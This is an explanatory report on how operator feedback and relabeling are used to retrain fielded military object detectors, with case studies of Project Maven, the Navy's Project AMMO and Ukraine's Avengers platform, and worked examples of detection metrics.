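# Operator feedback and continual relabeling for fielded military object detectors

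## What are a military detector and its feedback loop?

A detector is a machine-learning model that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "truck", and a confidence score. Armed forces run detectors on drone video and satellite imagery to find vehicles, people and equipment, mainly because there is so much imagery to review. Pierson (2026) argues in *Sensing the Threat* that no workforce can keep pace with it unaided. She was director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite and aerial pictures for the U.S. government.

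Operators, the analysts and soldiers who use a detector's output during a mission, correct that output as they work. They dismiss a box the detector drew around a shed, or mark a tank it missed. Developers can turn these corrections into labels, which record what is in an image and where, and train the next version of the detector on them. This cycle of output, correction and retraining is a feedback loop.

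### One drone frame

In this example, which uses invented scores, a frame of drone video shows a truck on a track, a decoy built to look like a tank, and an armored vehicle under a camouflage net. The detector computes a box for each object, with a class and a confidence score: "truck" at 0.91 for the truck, "tank" at 0.78 for the decoy, and "tank" at 0.22 for the vehicle under the net.

Confidence runs from 0 to 1 and ranks the boxes from strongest to weakest. A score is a probability only if developers have compared the scores with labeled images and found that they match. In that case, 78 in 100 boxes with a score of 0.78 are right.

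Detectors produce far more weak boxes than anyone could use, so the software hides every box that scores below a chosen display threshold. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, used a threshold of 0.35 when a detector pre-drew boxes on artificial pictures of military vehicles, and people then corrected the false and missing boxes by eye. At 0.35, the operator of the imaginary drone sees two boxes, and the third, on the netted vehicle, is hidden. At 0.20, the third box appears, along with a box on every shadow and woodpile that scores above 0.20. Pierson finds little doctrine in U.S. intelligence for handling confidence scores.

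The truck is a correct detection. The decoy is a false alarm, a detection where no such object is present. The netted vehicle is a miss because the detector does not mark it on the screen.

Whether a box on a decoy is an error depends on the list of classes. If the list has only "tank", the best result for a decoy is no box. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) presents a dataset with separate classes for metal tanks and plastic tanks, and nearly 3,000 images for each. Under those classes, "plastic tank" could be the right label for a decoy.

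### Precision and recall

Now suppose a longer recording contains 100 real vehicles. The detector shows 90 detections, and 72 of them are correct, each on a different vehicle. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, which is 72 out of 90, or 80%. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, which is 72 out of 100, or 72%. The other 18 detections are false alarms, and the detector misses 28 vehicles.

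An operator who checks all 90 boxes can, in principle, catch all 18 false alarms, but finding the 28 misses requires searching the imagery itself, because no box marks them. Ordinary review can therefore be enough to calculate precision, but calculating recall requires knowing about all 100 real objects.

Moving the threshold improves one measure and worsens the other. If a lower setting gave 130 detections with 80 correct, recall would rise to 80% and precision would fall to about 62%.

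Testers usually decide whether a detection is correct by comparing the detector's box with the labeled one. They divide the area the two boxes share by the area they cover together, a ratio called intersection over union. A common rule accepts a detection when the class is right and the ratio is at least 0.5. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, a comparison by European defense laboratories and companies, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) found that some detections scored badly because the label included a vehicle's gun barrel and the detector's box did not. They doubt that this matters much in the field, where the main thing is finding the vehicle.

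Researchers often combine all this into one figure, mean average precision (mAP), which averages precision over different levels of recall and over all classes. Stein and colleagues trained a detector on uncamouflaged vehicles only. It scored 86.6 mAP on uncamouflaged test images and 60.4 on vehicles under netting. The photographs were taken close up from the ground and the vehicles generally stayed visible, so the difficulty was telling vehicle types apart. In drone images, finding the vehicle is also difficult. Liezenga and colleagues tried eight families of publicly available detectors, and none exceeded 10% average precision on small objects seen from the air, under a strict rule for box overlap. Both studies tested research models, so their results don't show how a fielded military detector performs.

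All such scores assume that the test images are new to the detector. A held-out test set is a set of labeled images that developers use only to measure performance, not for training. Liezenga and colleagues' held-out set contained 3,316 frames from a military site in France and a test facility in Norway. Only the project's partners could see these frames, so no public model could have been trained on them.

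### How labels train a detector

A label for the drone frame would list a box and a class for each object. During training, the detector processes the frame and proposes many regions, each with a score. Software compares every region with the labeled boxes. A region that overlaps a box enough becomes an example of that object's class, and a region that overlaps none becomes an example of background. A formula called the loss turns each disagreement between score and label into a penalty, and the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the total penalty. It repeats this over thousands of images.

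So an object that nobody labeled normally counts as background. This is a consequence of the standard method, and nobody has to decide on it. Yang, Liang and Carin (2020), in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, point out that the usual loss assumes that a region without a box contains no object. In its simplest form, for a score *p* that a region holds some object, the penalty is:

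- −ln(*p*) where there is a label
- −ln(1 − *p*) where there is none.

Suppose the annotator overlooks the netted vehicle. The penalty is about 0.25 if the detector scores that region at 0.22, but about 2.30 if a better detector scores it at 0.90. Training therefore makes a larger correction to the better detector, wrongly pushing its score for the vehicle down.

Yang and colleagues measured how much missing labels harm a detector, using two public collections of everyday photographs. They compared deleting a share of the labels from every image with deleting the same share of whole images and leaving the rest fully labeled. With the number of labeled objects equal, the smaller, fully labeled set produced the better detector. They deleted labels at random, which is less harmful than the military case, where the vehicles people overlook are likely to be the well-hidden ones.

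The harm done by a missing label also depends on the detector's design. Two-stage detectors first propose regions that may hold an object and then classify them. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) found that missing labels hardly affected the proposing stage and attributed most of the trouble to the classifying stage. Yang and colleagues nonetheless improved their results by changing the loss in the proposing stage, so the source of the harm is not quite settled. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss*, regard two-stage detectors as more robust than one-stage detectors. That is awkward for drones, because the faster one-stage detectors are the ones that suit live video.

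Unless developers change the default, training treats unlabeled regions as background. *SparseDet* (2022) instead treats an unlabeled region as unknown if the detector scores it highly, and *An Iterative Labeling Method for Annotating Fisheries Imagery* (2022) leaves such regions out of training. The fisheries method also adds false alarms that people have rejected to the training data as examples of background, so a rejection has some value as a label.

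### The eight steps of the loop

Titles differ between organizations, and one person may hold two of these roles. In order, the loop runs as follows.

1. **Deploy.** Technical staff install an approved version of the detector and set its display threshold.
2. **Detect.** The detector processes incoming video with no person involved. In the example it marks the truck and the decoy.
3. **Review.** The operator confirms the truck and, if a closer look gives the decoy away, rejects that box. The netted vehicle gets attention only if the operator happens to spot it.
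4. **Capture.** Software saves the frame, the boxes and scores, the detector's version and what the operator did. Data managers decide what may leave the mission system.
5. **Relabel.** An annotator, a person whose task is to label images for training or testing, opens the frame and corrects or adds boxes for every object in it, the netted vehicle included.
6. **Retrain.** Developers train a new version, usually on old and new labels together.
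7. **Test.** Testers, preferably not the people who trained the model, measure it on the held-out test set and then try it in realistic use. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) keeps these apart: CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists testing of the model separately from testing in representative missions against realistic adversaries.
8. **Redeploy.** An official with the authority to do so accepts or refuses the new version. If the answer is yes, technical staff install it and the loop starts again.

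Civilian labeling tools cover the middle of this sequence. *Feedback-driven object detection and iterative model improvement for accurate annotations* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2024) describes a tool in which a model proposes boxes, people adjust, delete or add them, and the model trains on the result. Users can compare saved versions and restore earlier ones. On 200 photographs of crop rows, labeled in batches of ten, the method cut labeling time by up to 53.82% and was about as accurate as manual work. This is fair evidence that the mechanism works, but crops do not hide, as military targets may, and the people in the experiment only had to label, while an operator in the middle of a mission has other work to do.

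### Approving, labeling and self-updating

The phrase "human in the loop" blurs activities that have little to do with each other.

An operator who *approves a detection for use* decides that it is good enough to report, track or pass to a commander. The decision applies to one object at one moment and does not change the detector, so clicking "reject" on the decoy does not make the detector less likely to mark the next one.

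An annotator who *labels for training* makes a record that will be used to train a later model, and it has to meet a different standard. The box should be tight, the class should come from the agreed list, and the other objects in the frame need boxes too. Pierson notes that "tank" is often enough for analysis, whereas targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. An approval can therefore be right for the mission but too coarse for the training set. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* page lists converting analysts' structured observations into labels more effectively as an aim, which implies that the two differ.

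A model can also *update itself without people* by training on its own output. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier method that starts from three or four labeled examples per class and then adds model-generated labels on progressively harder images. Ordinary labeling can easily turn into this kind of self-training by accident. Tenckhoff and colleagues expect their tool to become fully automatic after enough rounds, after which no one would check the labels.

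Human approval of strikes and human review of training labels are independent. An armed force may require a person to authorize every strike and still train its detectors on labels that nobody has examined, or it may have excellent annotators but approve strikes carelessly in the field.

### What is different about military use

Ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of what was there, is scarce. An army can seldom inspect a vehicle behind enemy lines, whereas a developer of crop detectors can walk into the field and look. Researchers also face this shortage. Stein and colleagues had 15 classes of military vehicle but found camouflaged images for only seven. In tests by Liezenga and colleagues, the best publicly available model reached an average precision of only about 29% across the test set, even with the lenient overlap rule, and they concluded that training on military imagery is still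 crucial. Operator feedback is appealing largely because it helps fill this gap with data from real missions, though it also reflects the operator's own uncertainty about what was under a camouflage net.

Opponents hide and alter their equipment. In 2026 Russian trucks in Ukraine appeared in black and white stripes. The Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a note from the University of Texas, says this might work because such trucks are unlikely to be in the training data. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* adds that a detector may score a distorted truck below the confidence required for an attack, which is set separately from the display threshold. An older trick is to lay tires on the wings of parked aircraft. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching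 Missile Seekers* quotes U.S. Central Command's technology chief as saying that many vision models then have difficulty identifying a plane.

None of these accounts gives a measured drop in precision or recall. Business Standard also reports that the paint may have little effect on thermal cameras and could make trucks easier for people to spot. According to the experts in Chapple's *Zebra Trucks*, any vivid pattern will work only for a short time. But a pattern stops working only if someone collects images of it, labels them and retrains the detector before the paint changes again. Altered equipment is one cause of drift, a change over time that makes a detector's past training less reliable.

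Secrecy hinders that work. Pierson writes that military imagery is scattered across classification levels and organizations, that moving it between them slows each round, and that the restrictions routinely keep developers from the data they need for retraining. Results are often classified too, so outsiders can rarely check whether a new version improved on the old one. In the example, the operator who recognized the decoy may hold a clearance that the developer lacks. In that case, the frame never gets past the capture step, and the developer trains the next version without it.

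## What feedback loops have armed forces built?

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to run machine learning on drone video. In May 2018 a U.S. officer described how a Maven analyst could press a button labeled "train AI" and get a retrained detector in about a day. His talk is still the clearest public account of an operator's correction leading to a new version of a military detector. Officials and companies behind later programs in the United States, Ukraine and Russia have explained much less about who corrects the detector and where the corrections go.

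### Project Maven's "train AI" button

The officer, Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, was Maven's deputy chief. He spoke at a conference in Washington, and the defense trade publication C4ISRNET reported his remarks. In his example, the detector marks a palm tree as a person. The analyst presses the button, and the software saves video frames from before and after that moment. Staff move the frames from the theater of operations into a labeling pipeline. Annotators relabel them, the algorithm's developer retrains the detector, and Maven's team sends the new version back to the field. Floyd said the team had expected this to be slow but managed it in about a day or less.

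Saving frames from before and after the press makes sense for video. An analyst needs a moment to notice a mistake and react, so the error began some frames earlier. The drone also keeps moving, so the frames show the same palm tree from several angles, and one press can give annotators many examples. But the press only marks a moment, so an annotator who wasn't there has to work out what went wrong and label it.

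Maven sent its first detector to Africa Command, which is responsible for U.S. operations on most of that continent, and staff there retrained it six times in five days, or about once every 20 hours. Floyd explained that a detector trained on footage from one region may make silly mistakes when it is first used in another, so the rapid retraining was probably part of the initial adjustment. He did not present it as a routine pace. He also did not mention whether anyone tested each new version or whether an official approved it. Both steps may have happened, but with less than a day between versions, there would have been only hours for them.

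The speed mattered to Maven because its leaders fielded detectors before they were ready. Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book on the project, reports that Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran it, pushed minimally tested systems into active wars. Cukor argued that this was the only way to improve them and build soldiers' trust. By that reasoning, developers use errors from the field to improve the next version, and soldiers are left with a bad detector if that loop fails.

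Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first detectors in Somalia judged each video frame separately, so their boxes flickered on and off, and that they marked far too much. The analysts soon stopped using them. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, adds that the operators disconnected the software. Maven then sent someone who understood drone-video analysis to work beside the analysts and persuade them to try again. Some of them eventually changed their minds when the detector spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Even so, Kraus writes, more than half of its detections were wrong, a precision below 50%.

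Somalia falls under Africa Command, so this was very likely the deployment behind Floyd's six retrainings, though neither he nor Manson makes the connection. Both accounts can be true, since a team can retrain a detector quickly and still have a poor one. Feedback that depends on analysts pressing a button stops when the detector is at its worst, because analysts who have disconnected it have nothing to correct. The remedy in Somalia was to have a person on site.

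### Who relabeled Maven's frames

Floyd said some of the best labelers were airmen who spent their first three or four months in service labeling while they waited for orders or security clearances. This partly solves the problem that operators hold clearances other people lack, because at least some of the footage must have been open to people who didn't have their clearances yet.

Floyd called the results tremendous. Eight years later, Manson told The Wire China that volunteer labelers from the armed services had not been good or consistent enough, and that some got so fed up that they wrote expletives on the imagery. Maven then tried a series of companies, with varying success, and she says labeling still causes problems. Floyd was promoting a program in its first year, whereas Manson had hindsight and hundreds of interviews to draw on, and the move to paid companies supports her account.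 If the airmen's labels were as uneven as she reports, some of the versions that came back within a day were trained on bad labels.

### The 90-day cycle with the 18th Airborne Corps

Maven's detections originally appeared in whatever software analysts already used to watch drone video. In 2018 the project began developing its own display, Maven Smart System, which Palantir later built. The system shows detections on a map with other intelligence and helps users choose and strike targets. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020.

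Probasco (2024) studied this work for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in *Building the Tech Coalition*. She is an outside observer, but her evidence comes largely from interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors who took part. She and her team also watched one development exercise in June 2023. She leaves out technical details because the system is in use.

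The corps and its contractors worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and release. The cycles matched the timing of the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which soldiers practiced finding, selecting and firing on targets. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live rounds, so they quickly exposed software that did not work. The officer in charge set goals for each cycle instead of fixed requirements. Sometimes several companies competed on the same computer-vision task, and the lead contractor, ECS Federal, could drop one and bring in another. A separate company, MORSE Corporation, tested continuously. In Floyd's 2018 account, no one had been assigned this job.

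In this arrangement, soldiers gave feedback mostly by talking with company engineers. The engineers sat beside them, taught them the software and noted which features helped and which annoyed them. Some engineers also joined deployments abroad. When soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm worse, they told the developers, who improved it. Probasco doesn't say who labeled the images for that update, or whether detections that soldiers rejected were ever used as labels.

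Floyd's one day and the 90-day cycle cover different work. Floyd's figure was the time it took to retrain one detector on newly captured frames. The 90-day cycle produced a release of a large software product, including its interface, workflow and algorithms, and included an exercise to try it in. The weather episode suggests that developers could retrain a detector within a cycle, but how often they did so is unknown.

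### Validation in Maven Smart System

Today the software places a yellow box around each potential target. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute, explains that users can validate the labels Maven's detectors assign and that analysts remain responsible for doing so. A "label" here is the tag on the screen, and validating it means approving a detection for use. Each decision would be easy to save for training because the software already connects it to an image and a box, but CSIS, which saw unpublished Palantir documents, does not report that anyone saves these decisions for that purpose.

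Saved validations would also vary in quality. Kraus quotes an officer in Manson's book who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A training set built from such clicks would mostly repeat the detector's own predictions.

The reported scale of use makes careful correction harder. According to CSIS, Maven Smart System helped U.S. forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what was possible before the system. Manson told Hendrix that U.S. Central Command had put the campaign's total above 12,000 by early April, but she cautioned that the first day's figure need not be due to AI. An official at NGA, the imagery agency, gave her similar figures of fewer than 100 targets a day without computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once large language models were added. These target counts measure how much the system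 can process and don't show how many detections were right.

Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to go further and make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. The corps' targeting cell in the exercises had about 20 people, so each would have about 72 seconds per decision if they shared the work equally. That is enough time to dismiss a decoy, but probably not to redraw its box, pick the right class and search the rest of the frame for vehicles the detector missed. The number of users has also grown, to more than 20,000 in May 2025 and perhaps 80,000 a year later. CSIS derives the later figure from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The software therefore collects far more judgments than Maven's button could have in 2018, but users probably make most of them in a hurry.

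A 2026 change in oversight may also affect the feedback loop. In 2022 the Biden administration decided to split responsibility for Maven. NGA was to handle imagery work, including producing computer-vision models, while CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, paid for the Maven Smart System licenses and managed its text functions. In a memo of March 9, 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that oversight of Maven Smart System move entirely to CDAO within 30 days. CSIS describes this as a transfer of the software platform and does not say that model production moved with it. If production stayed at NGA, analysts now validate detections in software that CDAO oversees, and their corrections would have to pass to NGA for retraining the detectors.

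### NGA's labels

NGA took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023 and reports that Maven has since generated millions of labels. Besides turning analysts' structured observations into labels, NGA lists "increasing analyst feedback to models" among its objectives. It does not say how much feedback analysts give now. NGA still presents this as an aim years after Floyd's talk, which suggests that the button did not become a large and steady source of training data.

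NGA is buying labels instead. In August 2024 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced a call to industry worth more than $700 million, which he described as the U.S. government's largest request for data labeling. Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* quotes him as saying that a person must identify each object and then label it "in a very specific way" for the model. According to a news summary on NGA's site, global spending on data labeling was an estimated $800 million two years earlier, and NGA's money was expected to be spread over several years. Manson confirmed in 2026 that the contract was out.

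The contract pays for annotators whose only task is labeling, so they have time to label every object in a frame, which operators rarely do. But they work on whatever images they receive, so the contract makes Maven's loop faster only if those include the ones the current detector failed on.

Maven has also retrained detectors through special collection campaigns that did not rely on analysts pressing a button. When its algorithms failed in Ukraine in 2022, the Americans gathered satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had the vendors retrain on them. Manson told The Wire China only that this "took time". Kraus gives a rough limit, reporting that by May 2022, about three months into the invasion, the 18th Airborne Corps was regularly passing the locations of potential targets to Ukrainian forces. In 2023 the Americans began a similar effort for Chinese ships.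 It produced what Manson understands to be the strongest store of such data, but getting the resulting algorithms onto drones went badly, partly because the drone makers preferred their own. In both campaigns, someone at headquarters knew what was missing and ordered images of it. That works for obvious gaps, such as a widely reported column of tanks, but is less useful for small errors that only the analyst at the screen would notice.

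### The Navy's Project AMMO

Outside overhead imagery, the closest documented retraining pipeline is for underwater mine detection. The U.S. Navy sends uncrewed vehicles to search the sea floor for mines, and their detectors have to distinguish explosives from objects such as fishing traps. This work depends mostly on sonar, defense officials told gCaptain, a maritime news site. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, said the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii. A detector trained for one area may need retraining for the other.

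Verdict (2024) reports that the Navy turned to DIU in 2022 because its models were inaccurate and slow to adapt. Through a joint effort called Project AMMO, the Navy and DIU hired five companies to supply software for tracking, changing and redeploying models. DIU announced in June 2024 that all five would move from prototypes into production, according to the trade outlet ExecutiveBiz.

The main evidence that the feedback loop works comes from a Navy exercise in the fall of 2023. Ford, a Navy official quoted by the vendor Domino Data Lab, said that participants collected sensor data, trained new models against a wider range of threats and returned the updated models to operators. Neither Ford nor the vendors say who labeled the sonar data, or whether sailors' judgments about detections played any part. The Navy may have placed the objects on the sea floor itself for the exercise, which would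 have made labeling much easier than in a war.

Accounts differ on how much faster the updates became. DIU and the Navy give a reduction from six months to a few days, or 97%, in Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Latent AI, another of the five vendors, repeats this but also advertises an 18-fold reduction. Domino Data Lab has published several versions, in a webinar notice, in *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*, and in a summary of its case study, *U.S. Navy improves underwater mine detection with Domino Data Lab*.

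| Source | What was timed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIU and Navy, in Defense Daily | Model updates | 6 months | A few days |
| Latent AI | Model updates | Up to 6 months | A few days |
| Domino Data Lab, webinar notice | Model updates | 6 months | A few days |
| Domino Data Lab, strategy article | Retraining | 12 months | 6 days |
| | Deployment to vehicles | 6 months | 6 days |
| *U.S. Navy improves underwater mine detection with Domino Data Lab* | Retraining | 12 months | 2 weeks |
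| | Deployment to vehicles | 6 months | 2 weeks |

In every account, the time fell from months to two weeks or less, but only some of the figures match. A 97% cut from six months leaves five or six days, which is consistent with both "a few days" and Domino's six. A cut to two weeks would be about 92%. An 18-fold reduction leaves about ten days, which matches no other figure in the table. The companies may have measured at different stages of the project or counted different steps, but they do not explain the differences. DIU's account deserves the most weight because DIU was a customer, not a seller, though it also had an interest in making the project look good.

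If Domino's separate figures for deployment are right, putting a finished model onto the vehicles used to take six months by itself. The detectors Floyd described in 2018 served analysts at fixed sites, where replacing a model is comparatively simple. An underwater vehicle has limited power and computing hardware, and Latent AI's contribution was to fit models to that hardware and send updates remotely. A feedback loop for detectors on small drones would probably face the same deployment bottleneck, however quickly annotators worked.

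Campbell said the project had halved the time needed to search the sea floor for mines. That gain came from the whole system, and he did not say how much of it was due to retraining. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports a new award to Domino and its partners to continue developing, deploying and retraining models.

### Ukraine's Avengers

Ukraine has the largest collection of labeled battlefield imagery that any government has described in public. Its detection system, Avengers, runs inside DELTA, the software that Ukrainian forces use to manage the battle. A companion platform, Avengers Labs, lets developers train models on 5 million annotated frames of tanks, artillery, air defenses, infantry and drones. Most of these frames come from DELTA, and the defense ministry keeps adding new ones with practical value in combat, according to the ministry's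 *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.

The data therefore form a loop, in which frames from DELTA's video train the detector that processes DELTA's video. The ministry does not say who annotates the frames, how often it retrains the detector, or whether operators' corrections affect which frames are chosen. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* (2026) adds that new data arrive daily. It also describes how soldiers give quick feedback to weapons makers, who ran more than 550 tests in the first year of a dedicated proving ground. This feedback helps engineers improve their products, but it does not label training data.

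The ministry's own figures show growth in volume. Avengers detected 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week in 2024, according to *Ukraine showcases battlefield technology at NATO Edge 24*, a notice from NATO's communications agency (NCIA). The ministry has reported more than 50,000 video streams a month and, on its Avengers Labs page, more than 100,000.

The reported accuracy of Avengers has hardly changed. In 2025 the ministry said that Avengers identified about 70% of enemy equipment in video streams, and in 2026 that the system detected 70% of all enemy targets. These figures look like recall, but the ministry does not explain how it counted the targets actually present, and it does not report precision. The unchanged figure could mean that a growing dataset brought no improvement, that retraining only just kept up with Russian camouflage, or that officials repeated an old number.

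In 2026 Ukraine opened this data to others. The ministry launched the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment where defense companies train and test models on realistic battlefield data. In March a cabinet resolution extended access to foreign partners (RBC-Ukraine, *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data*, 2026). Partners can train models without direct access to the sensitive databases (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Permits Partners to Develop AI Based on Its Own Data*). On August 24 Britain signed an agreement that made it the first foreign country with access to Avengers Labs (UK government, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*). A defense source told Rozouvan that Britain might use the data to identify targets and support decisions (*UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, 2026).

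The terms limit what British developers can do with the data. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that the British defense ministry has invited proposals from up to a dozen companies. The companies will work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset. Ukraine also removes identifying details and delays the data's release to protect personnel who are still fighting. Nobody has said how long the delay is. A week would matter little for recognizing the shape of a tank, but a short-lived paint scheme could be out of use before an allied developer sees it.

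### Russia's platform

Russia announced a comparable service in October 2026. *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the defense ministry as saying that drone developers can now use recorded combat data to train neural networks. The repository holds "processed" video from first-person-view attack drones, other multirotor drones and fixed-wing aircraft. More than 40 organizations have joined. The ministry also mentions encryption and access controls.

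The Russian ministry doesn't explain whether "processed" means labeled or merely sorted and cut. It doesn't say who does the processing, and it gives no frame count, class list or accuracy figure. Sputnik's report includes no independent confirmation. The announcement is reasonable evidence that the ministry wants developers to have combat footage, but it doesn't show much about how well the arrangement works.

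### Sharing footage and returning corrections

A dataset can grow every day without anyone learning where the current detector fails. If Ukrainian annotators add 10,000 frames of tanks in open fields, the next detector will probably get better at finding tanks there, but it may still miss every vehicle under a camouflage net. An operator's correction is much smaller, often a few seconds of video, but it identifies a scene that a specific version of the detector got wrong. Developers can look for similar scenes, label them, and check whether the next version still makes the mistake.

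Public sources document data sharing much better than operators' corrections. Ukraine and Russia both describe sharing data, and Ukraine's ministry gives dataset sizes and terms of access. Floyd's 2018 account describes corrections going from an operator to an annotator and then into a new detector, but it comes from an official with a program to promote, and nothing as specific has appeared since. In the Navy's exercise, new field data led to new models within days, but there is no mention of a sailor correcting a detection. It's quite possible that Ukraine or the 18th Airborne Corps uses operators' corrections every day without disclosing it.

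The officials, vendors and observers who have described these programs don't report precision or recall on the same held-out test set before and after a particular retraining. They also don't report how many times analysts pressed Maven's button, how many presses produced usable labels, or how often a new version was worse and had to be withdrawn. Manson comes closest when she says that detection scores in Ukraine "started to come back up" after the vendors retrained, but she doesn't say how far. Without such figures, six retrainings in five days could each have improved the model, or the last five could have been attempts to repair a bad first update.

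## How does an operator's correction become a training label?

An operator can respond to a detector in five ways: reject a false alarm, change a class, adjust a box, add a missed object, or accept or ignore what is on the screen. Each response gives developers only part of what they need for training, and annotators usually supply most of the rest.

### What each correction teaches

When an operator *rejects a false alarm*, developers learn that the boxed region does not contain the object the detector named. They can use that region as a background example when training the next model. It is particularly useful because it adds more to the loss than ordinary background does. Under the simple loss −ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the detector's score, a patch of grass that scores 0.01 adds about 0.01. The decoy in the drone example scored 0.78, so labeling it as background adds about 1.51, roughly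 150 times as much.

Bowley, Mattingly and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of Altitude, Citizen Science and a Convolutional Neural Network*, measured how much such examples help in counting snow geese from drone images. Their earlier model mistook rocks for geese and overcounted by 88%. The team then ran the model over the full images after each pass through the training data, collected the background it had marked as geese, and added those pieces to the next pass. The overcount fell to about 5%. Experts had already labeled these images, so software could find the mistakes, whereas in the field an operator has to find them. False alarms and misses can also cancel out in a total, so precision may have improved less than the count did.

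An operator who rejects a "tank" box may be looking at a decoy, an empty field or a truck, and the rejection alone doesn't show which. If it is a truck and developers label the region as background, they train the next detector to overlook trucks.

*Changing the class* avoids that problem. The region becomes an example of "truck" and a counterexample of "tank". But the class the operator chooses may be too coarse for the training set, as with an approval.

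*Adjusting a box* teaches the next model where an object ends. In the crop-row experiment by Tenckhoff and colleagues, people corrected the model's boxes in each batch, and the average overlap between its new boxes and the reference boxes rose from 0.68 in the first batch to 0.83 in the last. Operators have little reason to adjust boxes during a mission because a loose box still shows where the vehicle is. Developers therefore can't assume a box is tight just because an operator left it alone.

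*Adding a missed object* changes a frame's training signal more than any other correction. It turns pixels that training would otherwise treat as background into an example of a vehicle the current detector misses. But operators can add only what they notice, so these corrections underrepresent the best-hidden vehicles.

### Accepting, ignoring and silence

An operator who looks at a detection and accepts it confirms the class, at least to the precision the mission requires. An operator who does nothing may agree with the box, but may also be busy, unsure, looking at another part of the screen, or aware of a mistake but unwilling to spend time on it. These reasons for inaction all look the same in the saved data.

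In the earlier example of 100 vehicles and 90 detections, suppose the operator rejects 10 of the 18 false alarms and does nothing else. If the software saves every remaining box as correct, it creates 80 labels, and 8 of them are false. The 28 vehicles that the detector missed get no label. If the software instead stores "approved", "rejected" and "not reviewed" as separate states, developers can leave unreviewed boxes out of training.

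Some developers deliberately train on boxes that nobody has reviewed. Etherton, Kay and colleagues, who trained models to recognize how trainees handle equipment in military medical exercises, automatically added high-confidence predictions to the training set and had people review only the most uncertain ones. This saves a lot of work, but wrong predictions made with high confidence also enter the training set.

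### Why a click is not yet a label

When an analyst rejects a palm tree that the detector marked as a person, as in the Maven example, the rejection applies only to that detection. The detector may also have missed two people standing beside the tree. If developers add the frame to the training set with no labels, they train the next detector to ignore both people. An annotator has to search the whole frame before developers can safely use it even as an example of background.

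A mission report has the opposite weakness, because it may record "two trucks and a launcher near the bridge" without giving a frame or a position in the image. The annotator has to find the right moment in the video and decide which shapes are the trucks. The launcher may not be visible, because the operator may have learned about it from a radio intercept. If the annotator then draws a box around the nearest camouflage net, the label is a guess, and enough such guesses would train a detector to mark camouflage nets as launchers.

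Commercial systems also keep feedback separate from training. Roboflow's *Human-in-the-Loop Computer Vision* describes a factory product in which operators mark detections as correct or incorrect. A separate team then filters for the errors, selects images and adds them to the dataset. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the division of work is sensible because factory operators don't have the time or training to build a dataset.

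### One correction from screen to training set

Suppose the imaginary drone's detector scores the armored vehicle under the net at 0.22, so the display hides the detection. The operator notices the vehicle anyway, clicks on it, chooses "armored vehicle" and returns to the mission.

The software first has to save the right frames. At 30 frames a second, saving ten seconds on either side of the click gives about 600 frames, and every box must stay attached to the correct one. *Augmented Annotation Phase 3* (Lee, 2020) describes a labeling system at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in which the boxes and the video were sometimes out of sync, because the web browser playing the video could not always identify the exact frame on the screen. Lee recommended converting the video to still images.

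An annotator then picks a clear frame, draws a tight box around the vehicle and searches the rest of the picture. Next, a tracking program carries the box through the neighboring frames, looking in each one for the area that most resembles the box's contents. Trackers can drift, for instance from a vehicle to the bushes beside it, so Lee's system also compares small distinctive features and ends the track when they stop matching. Camouflage probably makes drift more common because a netted vehicle resembles its surroundings. The annotator watches the result, trims the ends where the box has slipped, and deletes failed tracks. A track covers only one object, so a truck that drives into view four seconds later needs its own track.

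A second person then checks the work. In Lee's process, a subject-matter expert verifies the finished tracks. Bowley and colleagues used a stricter method, in which volunteers labeled the same images separately. The team kept an object only if at least two volunteers had drawn matching boxes, and it used the area the boxes shared. A model trained on these labels undercounted geese by about 4%, close to the result with expert labels. Working separately also prevents the first person's box from influencing the second person. However, this rule would discard the netted vehicle if only one person spotted it. Sending disagreements to a third person would keep the vehicle in consideration.

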